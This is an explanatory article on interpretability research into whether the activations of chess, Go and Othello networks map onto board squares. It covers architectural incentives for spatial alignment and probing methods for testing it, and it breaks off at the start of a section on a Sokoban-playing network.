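# Do the activations of board-game neural networks line up with the squares of the board?

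## What does it mean for a network's activations to mirror a board?

A neural network that plays chess, Go or Othello passes a description of the board through a stack of layers and outputs a score for each possible move, and usually a prediction of the result. Each layer turns one set of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In many game-playing networks, the activations keep the shape of the board, so a chess network has an 8×8 grid of them after each layer and a Go network has a 19×19 grid. Researchers often lay such a grid over a diagram of the board and treat the activations at e4's position as information about e4, an interpretation that the network's design makes plausible but does not guarantee.

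A *square* is a place on the real board (in Go, an intersection of two lines). A *position* is the place in the network's grid with the same index as that square. Chess players also use "position" for the whole arrangement of pieces, which we call the *board state*.

### The board as a stack of planes

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its input as a stack of planes, each the size of the board. For chess, twelve planes show where the pieces are, with one plane for each of the six piece types of the player to move and six more for the opponent's. Every entry in these planes is 0 or 1. With White to move, a white pawn on e4 appears as a 1 at e4 in the mover's pawn plane and a 0 at e4 in the other eleven.

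Two more planes record whether the board state has occurred before. The network receives these fourteen planes for each of the last eight board states, 112 in all. Seven more planes encode castling rights, the player's colour and two move counters, bringing the total to 119. This information isn't tied to any square, so each of the seven planes repeats a single number at all 64 positions. Go has only one kind of stone per player and needs 17 planes.

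*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines the activations of the trained chess network, whose input is always oriented toward the player to move. When Black is to move, the encoding turns the board around, so the position in the activations that matches e4 on White's turn matches d5 on Black's. Any map between activations and squares therefore has to account for whose turn it is, and "the e4 position" means e4 from the mover's point of view.

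### Convolutions, channels and neurons

AlphaZero's layers are convolutions. A 3×3 convolution computes the new number at a position from the old numbers at that position and its eight neighbours. Write h_k(x, y) for the entry of input plane k in column x and row y. One filter, with the number c, then produces

a_c(x, y) = ReLU( b_c + Σ w_c,k(i, j) · h_k(x + i, y + j) )

The sum runs over every input plane k and over i and j from −1 to 1, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The weights w and the threshold b do not depend on x or y, so the network applies the same filter at every square. If the filter responds to two pawns side by side, it responds to them anywhere on the board.

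The filter's outputs at all positions form a new plane, called a *channel*. The number at one position in that plane is a *neuron*. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2017) calls these a "feature map" and a "unit". It also notes that, because the weights are shared across positions, a 3×3 filter over b input channels has only 9b + 1 parameters, however large the board.

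Squares at the edge of the board lack some neighbours, so a 3×3 filter fits inside an 8×8 grid at only 36 places, and the grid would shrink with every layer. Designers prevent this by surrounding the grid with zeros. The early Go network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) used this padding to keep every layer at 19×19, and Liskowski and colleagues used it to keep theirs at 8×8.

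To show what the grid contributes, Liskowski and colleagues also imagine shuffling the squares of the board at random, in the same way for every game. A learner that treats the squares as an unordered list would face the same task as before, but a human player would no longer recognise anything. A convolution would also work less well, since its 3×3 windows would group unrelated squares. How well the windows fit the unshuffled game depends on the rules. As Silver and colleagues point out, the rules of Go are the same all over the board and depend on adjacent points, while in chess a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the board in one move.

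### AlphaZero's twenty layers

McGrath and colleagues count twenty layers in the chess network and record the activations at the end of each: 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 neurons. One can slice this block of numbers in two directions. Fix a position, and the slice holds 256 numbers, one from each channel. Fix a channel, and it holds 64 numbers, one for each position. From the second layer on, the activations z^l after layer l follow from those of the layer before:

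z^l = ReLU( z^(l−1) + g^l(z^(l−1)) )

Here g^l stands for two further 3×3 convolutions. The network also caps every activation at 15. The bare term z^(l−1) is the *residual connection*, which *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, also calls an identity or skip connection. The residual connection works entry by entry, so it adds the old number at e4 in channel 10 only to the new number at e4 in channel 10. Where the convolutions contribute zero, the old number passes through unchanged, which favours keeping information in place.

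The last layer feeds two output parts, the *policy head*, which gives the move probabilities, and the *value head*, which gives the expected result. Both begin with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. The policy head outputs an 8×8×73 array, so its output also has the shape of the board. Each of the 8×8 positions represents the square a piece leaves, and the 73 entries at that position represent the ways of leaving it: 56 moves along a rank, file or diagonal, eight knight's moves, and nine pawn promotions to a knight, bishop or rook.

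### How far information travels

The *receptive field* of a neuron is the set of input squares that can influence it. After AlphaZero's first convolution, this is a 3×3 window centered on the neuron's own square. Each residual block contains two more convolutions and extends the window by two squares in every direction, so after n blocks it reaches 1 + 2n squares from the neuron's own square.

On a chess board, a1 and h8 are seven diagonal steps apart. Since n blocks reach 1 + 2n steps, one corner can influence the opposite one only after three blocks. On a 19×19 Go board, opposite corners are 18 steps apart, so it takes nine blocks, because eight reach only 17 steps. Central squares need fewer blocks. No square on a chess board is more than four steps from e4, so two blocks are enough to bring the whole board within its reach.

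In a twenty-layer chess network, the receptive field limits only the first few layers. After those, the activations at e4 can contain information about a8. Some networks remove the limit earlier. The Go program KataGo, introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), has global pooling layers that take the mean and maximum of whole channels and pass the results to every position at once.

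### Tokens for squares and tokens for moves

A transformer, the type of network used in language models, holds a list of vectors called tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a mixture of information from the other tokens, with weights that depend on the input. A small network then processes each token separately.

The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's training method, and its newer networks are transformers with one token for each of the 64 squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies one with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies the same network, gives its width as 768 numbers per token. Each *square token* corresponds to a position in a convolutional network, and its 768 numbers correspond to the channels. The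 distance between squares matters much less than in a convolutional network, because attention can connect a1 with h8 in the first layer.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) build each square's token from twelve numbers that mark which piece, if any, stands on the square, and the same twelve for each of seven earlier board states. They argue that this lets a token specialise to its square, whereas other designs make it represent the entire board. Attention alone doesn't encode which squares are neighbours, so the network adds to the attention scores terms that depend on the pair of squares and the board state.

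A chess transformer need not have a token for each square. Monroe and colleagues mention Maia-2, a model that predicts human moves, which turns each channel of a convolutional network's output into a token, so each token covers the whole board. Allie, which also predicts human moves, receives the game as a sequence of moves. Its twelfth move token represents the twelfth move, wherever on the board it was played, and no part of the network corresponds by its index to a particular square such as e4.

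Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, takes a list of moves as input, but its activations still encode the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers trained 64 linear probes, small models that each successfully recovered one square's contents from the activations. All 64 probes use the same vector, the running total to which the layers add their results, so the location of information in such a model does not indicate which square it describes.

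### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A network's activations can mirror the board through *spatial alignment*, where the activations at the e4 position, for example, represent information about e4. McGrath and colleagues rely on this when they overlay activations on board diagrams. They call it "a strong assumption" because the architecture favours it but does not strictly enforce it.

The same phrase can also mean that a single neuron or channel has a readable meaning, such as "a pawn stands here". This is called *basis alignment*, because "basis" is the mathematical term for the set of coordinates used to write a vector. Without it, a readable fact corresponds only to a combination of neurons.

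A toy network shows how the two can differ. It has two positions, e4 and d5, and two channels. For each square, it stores whether a pawn stands there (P is 1 or 0) and whether the opponent attacks it (A is 1 or 0). Suppose e4 holds a pawn that the opponent does not attack, while d5 is empty and under attack. The table shows the four neurons under three ways of storing these facts.

| Storage | e4 position, channel 1 | e4 position, channel 2 | d5 position, channel 1 | d5 position, channel 2 |
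|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: P and A, each at its own square's position | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed: P + A and 1 + P − A, each at its own square's position | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped: P and A, each at the other square's position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With plain storage, both spatial alignment and basis alignment hold. With mixed storage, only spatial alignment holds. The e4 position still contains everything about e4, and adding its two channels, subtracting one and halving the result gives P. But channel 1 has the value 1 at both positions, once for a safe pawn and once for an empty square under attack, so nobody could interpret that channel alone.

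Swapped storage gives the opposite result. Every neuron has a clear meaning, but a researcher who laid channel 1 over a board diagram would draw the pawn on the wrong square, d5. A convolutional network could move its information off the matching squares in a single step, because a 3×3 filter with a weight of 1 on its left-hand neighbour and 0 everywhere else copies an entire plane one file to the side. The network would also have to cancel the copy that the residual connection carries forward.

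Spatial alignment is also a matter of degree. If every grid position held a full description of the board, all 64 would carry information about e4. The grid works as a map only if the e4 position carries more information about e4, or carries it in a more accessible form, than the other positions do.

A real network may also have basis alignment without spatial alignment. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the board state, then turned the branches where the neuron is highly active into readable rules about the game. Those neurons are candidates for basis alignment, but spatial alignment is impossible in OthelloGPT because the model has no position for any square.

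In a transformer with one token per square, the token's index identifies the square an activation belongs to, but it is often unclear whether a neuron has a meaning. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) displays learned features, each a combination of neurons, as one activation per square. The study used human judges to assess meaning. Three chess players scored such features and the network's raw neurons, without knowing which was which, for how consistent and how complex the pattern behind each one was.

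## Why would training keep each square's information at its own position?

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs. AlphaZero's training brings its predictions closer to the moves its search favoured and the results of its games. This objective doesn't specify where in the network a fact about e4 should be. As McGrath and colleagues point out, scrambling an image's pixels preserves the information in it. A network could scramble the squares in one layer, unscramble them before the output, and choose exactly the same moves. If training tends to leave information in place, it must be because some arrangements are easier to build and learn than others.

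### Staying in place needs no weights

The residual connection lets a block in AlphaZero preserve a whole plane unchanged. For example, if the weights that feed channel 10 are all zero, the output of the convolutions, g, adds nothing to that channel. ReLU and the cap of 15 don't change its values either, because activations from an earlier block already lie between 0 and 15.

Moving the plane takes more work. Suppose that every number should move one file to the right, so that d4's number arrives at e4. Write z(x, y) for the old plane. The residual connection has already put z(x, y) at each position, so the convolutions must both remove the old number and supply the new one:

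g(x, y) = z(x − 1, y) − z(x, y)

Leaving aside the normalisation inside the block, the first convolution can copy the plane into a spare channel by using a weight of 1 at the centre of its kernel (the 3×3 array of weights). The second then needs a weight of 1 on the left-hand neighbour and −1 at the centre. These three weights have to be accurate. If the last is −0.9 instead of −1, a tenth of the old plane is still added to the new one. Even with exact weights, the new plane gives the network no new information about the board.

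Shifting a plane one file to the right loses information, because the numbers on the right-hand file move off the board and zeros from the padding fill the left-hand file. This discards 8 of the 64 numbers in a chess plane and 19 of the 361 in a Go plane. The network could save the lost file in another channel, but that would take still more weights.

The residual connection favours keeping information in place, but the convolution does not. The basic Othello networks of Liskowski and colleagues help separate the two effects because they are plain stacks of convolutions. In a plain stack, a plane survives only if some weight carries it forward. A kernel with a 1 at its centre keeps the plane in place, and a kernel with a 1 beside its centre shifts it. Liskowski and colleagues' training penalises large weights, but the penalty is the same for both kernels. A residual connection carries the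 plane forward in place without needing any weight.

A plain stack of convolutions still has a slight bias toward the matching square, because its windows overlap. Along a single rank, each convolution passes a neuron numbers from the file to its left, its own file and the file to its right. Two convolutions therefore create nine routes to a neuron, of which three start at its own file, two at each neighbouring file and one at each file two steps away. With random initial weights, the neuron's own file tends to influence it most because it has the most routes.

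This bias fades with depth. The largest of the basic Othello networks has eight convolutions, which on a board without edges would give 6,561 routes to a neuron, with 1,107 starting at its own file and 1,016 at each neighbouring file. A residual connection adds a route that goes straight from a position to itself without passing through any weights, however deep the network is.

The ease of storing information matters only if later layers still need it, and they do need the locations of pieces. McGrath and colleagues note that AlphaZero's policy has to put its probability on legal moves, so the network must carry the locations forward to its last layer. If the network no longer encodes a knight on g1 by layer 20, it can't propose a knight move from g1.

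### A kernel can shift the board but not shuffle it

A 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels and 256 output channels has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. An unrestricted linear map from all 16,384 activations of one AlphaZero layer to all 16,384 of the next would have 16,384², or about 268 million, which is 455 times as many. Both maps can connect any input channel to any output channel, so they differ only in how they connect positions.

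| Type of layer | Separately adjustable links between positions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted linear map | 4,096 (every pair of positions) | 268,435,456 |
| Local, with its own weights at each position | 484 (every position with itself and its neighbours) | 31,719,424 |
| 3×3 convolution | 9 (one for each place in the window) | 589,824 |

The middle row describes a layer that AlphaZero doesn't use, but it shows that locality alone would slow a shuffle without preventing it. Such a layer could swap the contents of e4 and e5 and leave the rest of the board unchanged, and a long enough series of swaps between neighbours can produce any arrangement of the 64 squares.

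Weight sharing is much more restrictive. A kernel can move each number in a plane intact only if it has a single nonzero weight, which moves every number the same distance in the same direction. Any nonzero shift pushes part of the plane off the board. Of the roughly 10^89 ways to rearrange 64 squares, a single shared kernel can therefore produce only one without loss, the one that leaves every square where it is.

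A deep network is more flexible than a single kernel because the padding lets it work out where each square is on the board. If a 3×3 kernel of ones passes over a plane of ones, it gives 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. Leela Chess Zero's input includes a constant plane of this kind. Monroe and colleagues describe it as a relic that the designers added to help convolutional networks detect edges.

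From such clues, later layers can build a mask m that is 1 on chosen squares and 0 elsewhere. The network can then move information on those squares only:

ReLU( z(x − 1, y) + 15·m(x, y) − 15 )

Where m is 1, this expression gives the left-hand neighbour's number. Where m is 0, it gives zero, because no activation exceeds 15. With enough masks and layers, a convolutional network could shuffle the squares' information between positions. But the masks would take up channels that the network could otherwise use for chess.

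### The input and output are both arranged by square

If AlphaZero's policy head only mixes channels within each position, it has to compute the 73 entries for moves by the piece on e4 from the 256 numbers at e4's position. Any information it uses for those entries must then be at that position by the last layer. The input planes are also arranged by square, so if a middle layer moved the information elsewhere, a later layer would have to move it back.

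This pressure applies to the square a piece leaves. The entry for the pawn move e2–e4 is at e2, so if e4 is a good square for that pawn, the network needs to represent this at e2's position. Even a well-aligned network should therefore hold a good deal of information about other squares at e2.

The value head has no such arrangement, because it produces one number for the whole board. The Othello networks take in the board as 8×8 planes, but they have no grid at the output. They end in a hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer of 60, one for each possible move. The hidden layer has a separate weight for every position and channel in the last grid. If training had rearranged that grid in some fixed way, rearranging the weights to match would give the same output. In such a network, only the convolutions favour keeping each square's information at its own position.

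### Which coordinates are special?

A *privileged basis* is a set of coordinates that the architecture or the training treats differently from a rotated set. We can test whether the architecture privileges a layer's coordinates by rotating the layer's activations, so that each new number is a blend of the old ones, and changing the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. If the result is a network of the same kind that computes the same function, the architecture doesn't privilege the original coordinates.

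Convolutions favor keeping each square's information at its own position. If a network blended the numbers at e4 and d5, the next layer would have to separate them while treating the rest of the board normally. A shared kernel can't do that because it applies the same weights everywhere. If the blended squares were far apart, a 3×3 window also couldn't cover both.

Convolutions don't privilege particular channels. The kernel has a full 256×256 table of weights at each of its nine places, and these weights can compensate for any rotation of the channels that is the same at every position. ReLU can't compensate for it, because it acts on each number separately. Suppose two channels at some position have the values 3 and −1. ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about 2.83 and 1.41, which ReLU leaves unchanged because both are positive, and rotating back gives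 3 and −1. The rotated network therefore computes something different, so ReLU does privilege the channels.

This favours storing each feature in a single channel, but it doesn't determine which one. Swapping channels 10 and 200 throughout the network doesn't change its behaviour, so two training runs may well put the same feature in different channels. ReLU also doesn't force features into separate channels. The toy network mixed two features by storing P + A and 1 + P − A, where P marks a pawn and A an attack. Both values are always 0, 1 or 2, so ReLU passes them on unchanged. In a convolutional network, locality, shared weights and residual connections all encourage spatial alignment, while basis alignment depends mainly on ReLU.

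### Why a transformer's channels are less special

In a transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its results is the *residual stream*. No ReLU acts on it directly. The formula for attention given by Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, shows why this matters:

e_ij = (x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)^T / √d

Here x_i is the vector of token i, W^Q and W^K are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vector. A higher score e_ij means that token i receives more information from token j. Suppose we rotate every token's vector by the same matrix R, so that x_i becomes x_i R, and replace W^Q with R^T W^Q and W^K with R^T W^K. Every score stays the same, because R R^T is the identity and so x_i R R^T W^Q equals x_i W^Q, and likewise for W^K.

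The other matrices that take input from the stream can undo the rotation in the same way, and those that write to it can apply it. The small network inside each layer applies its nonlinear step only after its first matrix has transformed the token, so this step gives a privileged basis to the hidden neurons but not to the stream. Layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's numbers and rescales the result, complicates the argument slightly because the subtraction singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal. However, it doesn't favour any individual channel.

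In a transformer with square tokens, the small network processes each token separately, and the residual connection adds e4's old vector to its new one. Blending e4's token with d5's would disrupt this separate processing, so the architecture favours spatial alignment much more than basis alignment.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, could still reintroduce a preference for single channels. Plain gradient descent behaves the same way in rotated coordinates, but Adam, a widely used optimiser, does not, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients.

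With Adam, the path that training takes depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam's first step is about equally large for both. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 1.41 and 2.83, and Adam again takes equal steps. Rotated back, those steps change only the first of the original weights. This applies to the Chessformer models, which Monroe and colleagues trained with two variants of Adam, Nadam for engine play and AdamW for predicting human moves.

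The calculation shows that Adam distinguishes the channels, but not that features end up on them. One could measure the effect by training the same chess transformer with Adam and with plain gradient descent, then comparing how strongly the activations concentrate in single channels. The Chessformer experiments do not include this comparison.

### The case for square tokens in Chessformer

Monroe and colleagues give a different reason to expect spatial alignment, based on how much each token has to represent. A Chessformer token needs only 12 numbers to describe the piece on its own square, but 64 × 12 = 768 to describe the whole board. Including the seven earlier board states raises these counts to 96 and 6,144.

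If each token covers its own square, the network can divide the work into 64 parts and process them all with the same weights. Monroe and colleagues argue that this "greatly reduces the load on parameters". They cite emerging evidence that when tokens stand for moves instead, each token reconstructs the whole board, so the model repeats much of the same work at every token.

Chessformer's policy head scores a move by combining a vector computed from the starting square's token with one computed from the destination's token. For e2–e4, the network can therefore keep facts about the pawn at e2 and facts about the destination at e4, whereas AlphaZero needs both at e2. The value head averages the 64 tokens, and an average doesn't depend on their order, so training the value head doesn't favour keeping any fact at a particular square.

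Attention alone doesn't encode which squares are neighbours, so a transformer with square tokens also needs a good description of the board's geometry. Monroe and colleagues criticise an earlier chess transformer for numbering the squares in a single line and weakening attention with distance along it. In the standard notation for board states, the line runs from a8 to h1. This puts those two corners as far apart as possible, although a bishop can travel between them in one move. It also makes h5 and a4 adjacent on the line, although they are on opposite edges of the board.

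Monroe and Chalmers, and later Monroe and colleagues, trained small models that differed mainly in how they encode the board's geometry, so comparing them helps show how much the encoding matters. *Absolute* encoding adds a learned vector to each token, depending on its square. *Relative* encoding adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the horizontal and vertical distance between the two squares. All pairs of squares one knight's move apart in the same direction therefore share a number, which resembles weight sharing in a convolution.

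The third encoding in each study is more flexible. The 2024 study gave each pair of squares its own learned vectors. The 2026 study used Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), which computes a number for each pair of squares from a compressed summary of the board state. The table shows how often the models predicted the right move.

| Encoding | Engine moves, 2024 | Engine moves, 2026 | Human moves, 2026 |
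|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 57.44% | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| Relative | 58.23% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| Most flexible | 59.27% | 58.5% | 55.4% |

These differences are large for models of this size. In the 2024 experiments, the most flexible encoding gained 1.83 percentage points over the absolute one, while doubling the model's size gained about 1.5. In 2026, the GAB model for engine moves was 83 Elo points stronger than the absolute one. Its slightly larger size (4.01 million parameters against 3.67 million) doesn't explain the gain, because a GAB model with only 2.51 million parameters played about as well as the absolute model. Relative encoding helped with engine moves but not with human moves.

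These experiments show that a chess transformer plays better when it has a better description of the board's geometry. But all of the models compared have one token per square, so the experiments can't show that square tokens cause each square's information to stay at its own position.

A closer comparison is with Maia-2, whose tokens each cover the whole board. Maia-2 has 23 million parameters and matches 52.0% of human moves. A Chessformer with about 5 million parameters matches 54.0% when it sees only the current board state, as Maia-2 does. One would expect this if specialised tokens use parameters more efficiently, but the two models also differ in their other layers and in their training, so the tokens may not explain the whole difference. Accuracy also does not show where a model stores its information.

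### What the incentives leave open

McGrath and colleagues expect spatial alignment in AlphaZero because of its board-shaped layers and residual connections, but they allow for exceptions because neither strictly enforces it. When they broke AlphaZero's activations down into recurring patterns, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They suggest that spatial correspondence may break down, that they may have extracted the wrong number of patterns, or that a pattern may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier layers.

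Exceptions are most likely for facts that don't belong to any square. AlphaZero receives castling rights as constant input planes, which the residual connections can preserve as easily as any others. But the network must compute who is winning, and that fact has no natural position. The network could repeat it at every position, which would take up a whole channel, or store it at positions that hold little else. The Go network Leela Zero, for instance, stores some information about the whole board along an edge. It also shifts some of its features by one row.

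In a transformer, attention makes it much easier to move information, and where the information goes can depend on the board state. To swap the contents of two tokens, a layer would still have to cancel what the residual connection carries forward. It could do this by having each token attend to itself and subtract the result. Monroe and Chalmers found that tokens in their largest model, with 243 million parameters, rarely attend to themselves, although this is common in language models.

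This finding suggests that e4's token keeps its own information mainly through the residual connection, while attention brings in information from elsewhere. It does not rule out an exchange, because the small network in each layer could also do the cancelling. Even if every token keeps its own square's facts, it may gather so many others that they make up most of what it represents.

To find out which incentive matters most, one would have to change them one at a time. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's architecture without changing it, and the Chessformer experiments varied the encoding. Liskowski and colleagues describe a shuffled Othello board as a thought experiment, which could be turned into a test. We could train a convolutional network with residual connections on boards whose squares are shuffled the same way in every game, and shuffle the policy output to match. The residual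 connections and the output would still make it useful to keep each square's information in place, but the 3×3 windows would no longer group squares that are neighbours in the game. If each square's information still stayed at its own position, spatial alignment would not require the board's true geometry.

Shuffling the squares before training should not affect how well a transformer with absolute encoding learns, or the extent to which it keeps each square's information in that square's token. Each square has its own learned vector, and before training nothing marks the vectors of neighbouring squares as related. Shuffling therefore only changes the squares' names, provided that the input, the output and the special rules for promotion all change together. The same holds for GAB, which can learn a separate number for every pair of squares, but not for relative encoding, which depends on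 the distances between them. So in a transformer with absolute encoding or GAB, spatial alignment can't depend on the tokens being laid out like the board.

Removing the residual connections would test the other main cause in both transformers and convolutional networks. The result would be harder to interpret, because deep networks often train poorly without these connections, and a weaker network might store less about every square. A cleaner test would keep the connections and shuffle only the policy output, so that the network had to output its conclusions about e4 at another position. If the incentive argument is right, information about e4 should stay at e4's position through most of the layers and move only near the end.

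## How can one test whether a position or a channel carries square-specific information?

A researcher needs three findings to say that e4's position in a trained chess network corresponds to the square e4. Information about e4 is *present* at that position if some readout can recover it from the activations there. It is *specific* if readouts recover it more accurately from that position than from others. The network *uses* it if changing those activations changes the output.

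Information about a square can be present at a position without being specific to it, and it can be both without affecting the network's move. If a network copies the whole board to every position, the contents of e4 are present at e4's position but not specific to it. If a residual connection carries a plane marking the pawns' squares to the last layer and no weight there uses it, the information is present and specific, but the last layer's copy has no effect on the move. Probes can establish presence and specificity, but interventions such as activation patching are needed to show an effect on the move.

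### A grid of probes

McGrath and colleagues trained each linear probe on all 16,384 activations of an AlphaZero layer. For a yes-or-no fact, such a probe computes σ(w·z + b), where z holds the activations, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on new board states, the fact is present somewhere in the layer, in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

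The probe's weights are a poor guide to which positions carry the information. McGrath and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, because a probe with so many weights could otherwise fit noise. Their example is a channel that is positive wherever the player can capture the opponent's queen and zero elsewhere. The penalty may leave nonzero weights only at the squares where queens are captured most often, so the probe misses captures on other squares even though the channel is positive there too. A zero weight at d5 therefore doesn't mean that d5's position lacks the information.

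Restricting each probe to a single position avoids this problem. As an illustration, take one layer of AlphaZero and train a separate probe for every pair of a position a and a square b. The probe receives only the 256 numbers at a and predicts the contents of b, which may be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece. Let A(a, b) be its accuracy on games that were not in its training data. The results form a 64×64 grid, with the matching pairs on the diagonal. A simple score for the layer is

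S = (mean of A(b, b) over 64 squares) − (mean of A(a, b) over the 4,032 pairs with a ≠ b)

S is zero if every position describes the whole board equally well, and large if each position describes only its own square. If the network has moved everything one file to the right, the high accuracies lie on a line beside the diagonal, and S is negative.

If d5's position describes e4 as well as e4's own position does, the off-diagonal mean may still be low because of the other 62 positions. Recording how far A(b, b) exceeds the best accuracy from the other 63 positions, for each square b, would reveal such cases. The accuracies should also give each kind of content equal weight. Otherwise, a probe that always answers "empty" scores 95% on a square that is empty in 95% of board states.

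Piece locations are easy to test for, but the input already supplies them at the matching positions. A fact such as "the opponent attacks square b" is a more demanding test, because the network has to work it out from information about other squares and could store the result at any position.

### Two squares that usually agree

High accuracy away from the diagonal can come from correlations between squares in the game rather than from the network. After White castles kingside, the king stands on g1 and a rook on f1, so each fact helps to predict the other. Suppose a sample of 10,000 board states contains 4,500 with both pieces on these squares, 4,500 with neither, 500 with only the king and 500 with only the rook. Knowing whether the king is on g1 is then enough to predict whether a rook is on f1 with 90% accuracy.

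Suppose also that g1's position stores only whether the king is on g1. A probe on that position can detect the king perfectly. It can also predict whether the rook is on f1 with 90% accuracy by giving the same answer as for the king, although the position stores nothing about f1.

To make the two squares independent, we can keep 500 board states of each of the four kinds. In these 2,000 states, the king's location doesn't help predict the rook's, and the probe's accuracy on f1 drops to chance (50%). The table compares this position with one that stores both facts.

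| Board states | Stored at g1's position | Accuracy on g1 | Accuracy on f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | King only | 100% | 90% |
| All 10,000 | King and rook | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 balanced | King only | 100% | 50% |
| 2,000 balanced | King and rook | 100% | 100% |

The two kinds of storage differ by only 10 points on the full sample, which a slightly noisy probe could obscure, but by 50 points on the balanced sample. The probe should be both trained and tested on balanced boards, because a probe trained on the full sample may rely on the king even where the position also stores the rook.

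Balancing treats only one pair of squares at a time, so if g1's position also stores the contents of h1, a probe could still infer the rook on f1 from an empty h1. Placing pieces at random would make all squares independent at once, but would also produce boards with three kings or none. The network never trained on such boards, so its activations on them may not reflect how it handles real games.

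### What the other controls rule out

One can also run the same grid on the raw input. There, g1's position holds only g1's own contents, its recent history and the planes that are constant across the board, which in AlphaZero include castling rights, so any accuracy on f1 must come from these. If accuracy on f1 is 90% at both the input and a later layer, the comparison gives no evidence that the network has brought information about f1 to g1. If accuracy rises to 98% at the later layer, the network has either brought information about f1 to g1 or made the clues already at g1 easier to read.

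This last possibility requires a second control, an untrained network with the same architecture. McGrath and colleagues point out that even random layers turn the input into many more numbers, and a linear probe can use the extra combinations. One should credit training with the result only if the probe does better on the trained network than on the random one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a probe on Leela Chess Zero predicts the destination of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reaches only 15% on a randomly initialised copy, so the probe can't be computing the move by itself.

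For spatial alignment, the untrained network instead shows how much alignment the architecture produces without training. Its convolutions and residual connections already favour the matching square, so its grid will have a strong diagonal. Training may even lower S, since a good network brings information about distant squares to each position. A high score in a trained network is still evidence of alignment, but if the untrained network scores as high, the architecture is enough to explain it.

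A probe may also score well by learning the task itself rather than by reading information already in the activations, and random labels help check for this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

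On the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task, but it was much better at memorising the random labels, reaching 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. This is a good reason to start with linear probes on a board network too.

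Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

Critics question what a random task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label creates a rather trivial task that is best solved by pure memorisation and bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on the task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

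In the probe grid, selectivity can be zero even when e4's position carries the contents of e4. Suppose the position stores the thirteen possible contents in separate channels, and we give each content a random yes-or-no label. A linear probe can read any such labelling perfectly by giving a positive weight to each "yes" channel and a negative weight to each "no" channel. The real and random tasks would both score 100%, so selectivity would be zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly treats low selectivity as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe has used, which is a weaker conclusion than that the information is missing.

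For boards, breaking the link between activations and labels altogether is safer. McGrath and colleagues used a random number for each board state as the target, to check that their probes weren't simply able to separate arbitrary points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two finer controls on language models, where a probe could do well just by inferring an activation's place in the text. One gives every activation from the same place the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same place, which preserves how common each label is there.

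Both controls also work for board networks when a single probe is used for all squares. Such a probe might recognise an edge square from the effects of padding and predict whatever usually stands there. We can measure how well it recognises squares by training it to predict a fixed random label for each square. We can measure what it adds beyond each square's usual contents by shuffling the real contents among board states, separately for each square. A probe that scores no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones has extracted no information about the particular board state.

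### One position against its neighbourhood

Giving a probe more positions to read can show whether a fact is spread over several of them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried this on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network is convolutional and also recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next. Its activations have 32 channels, each with the same 8×8 shape as the board.

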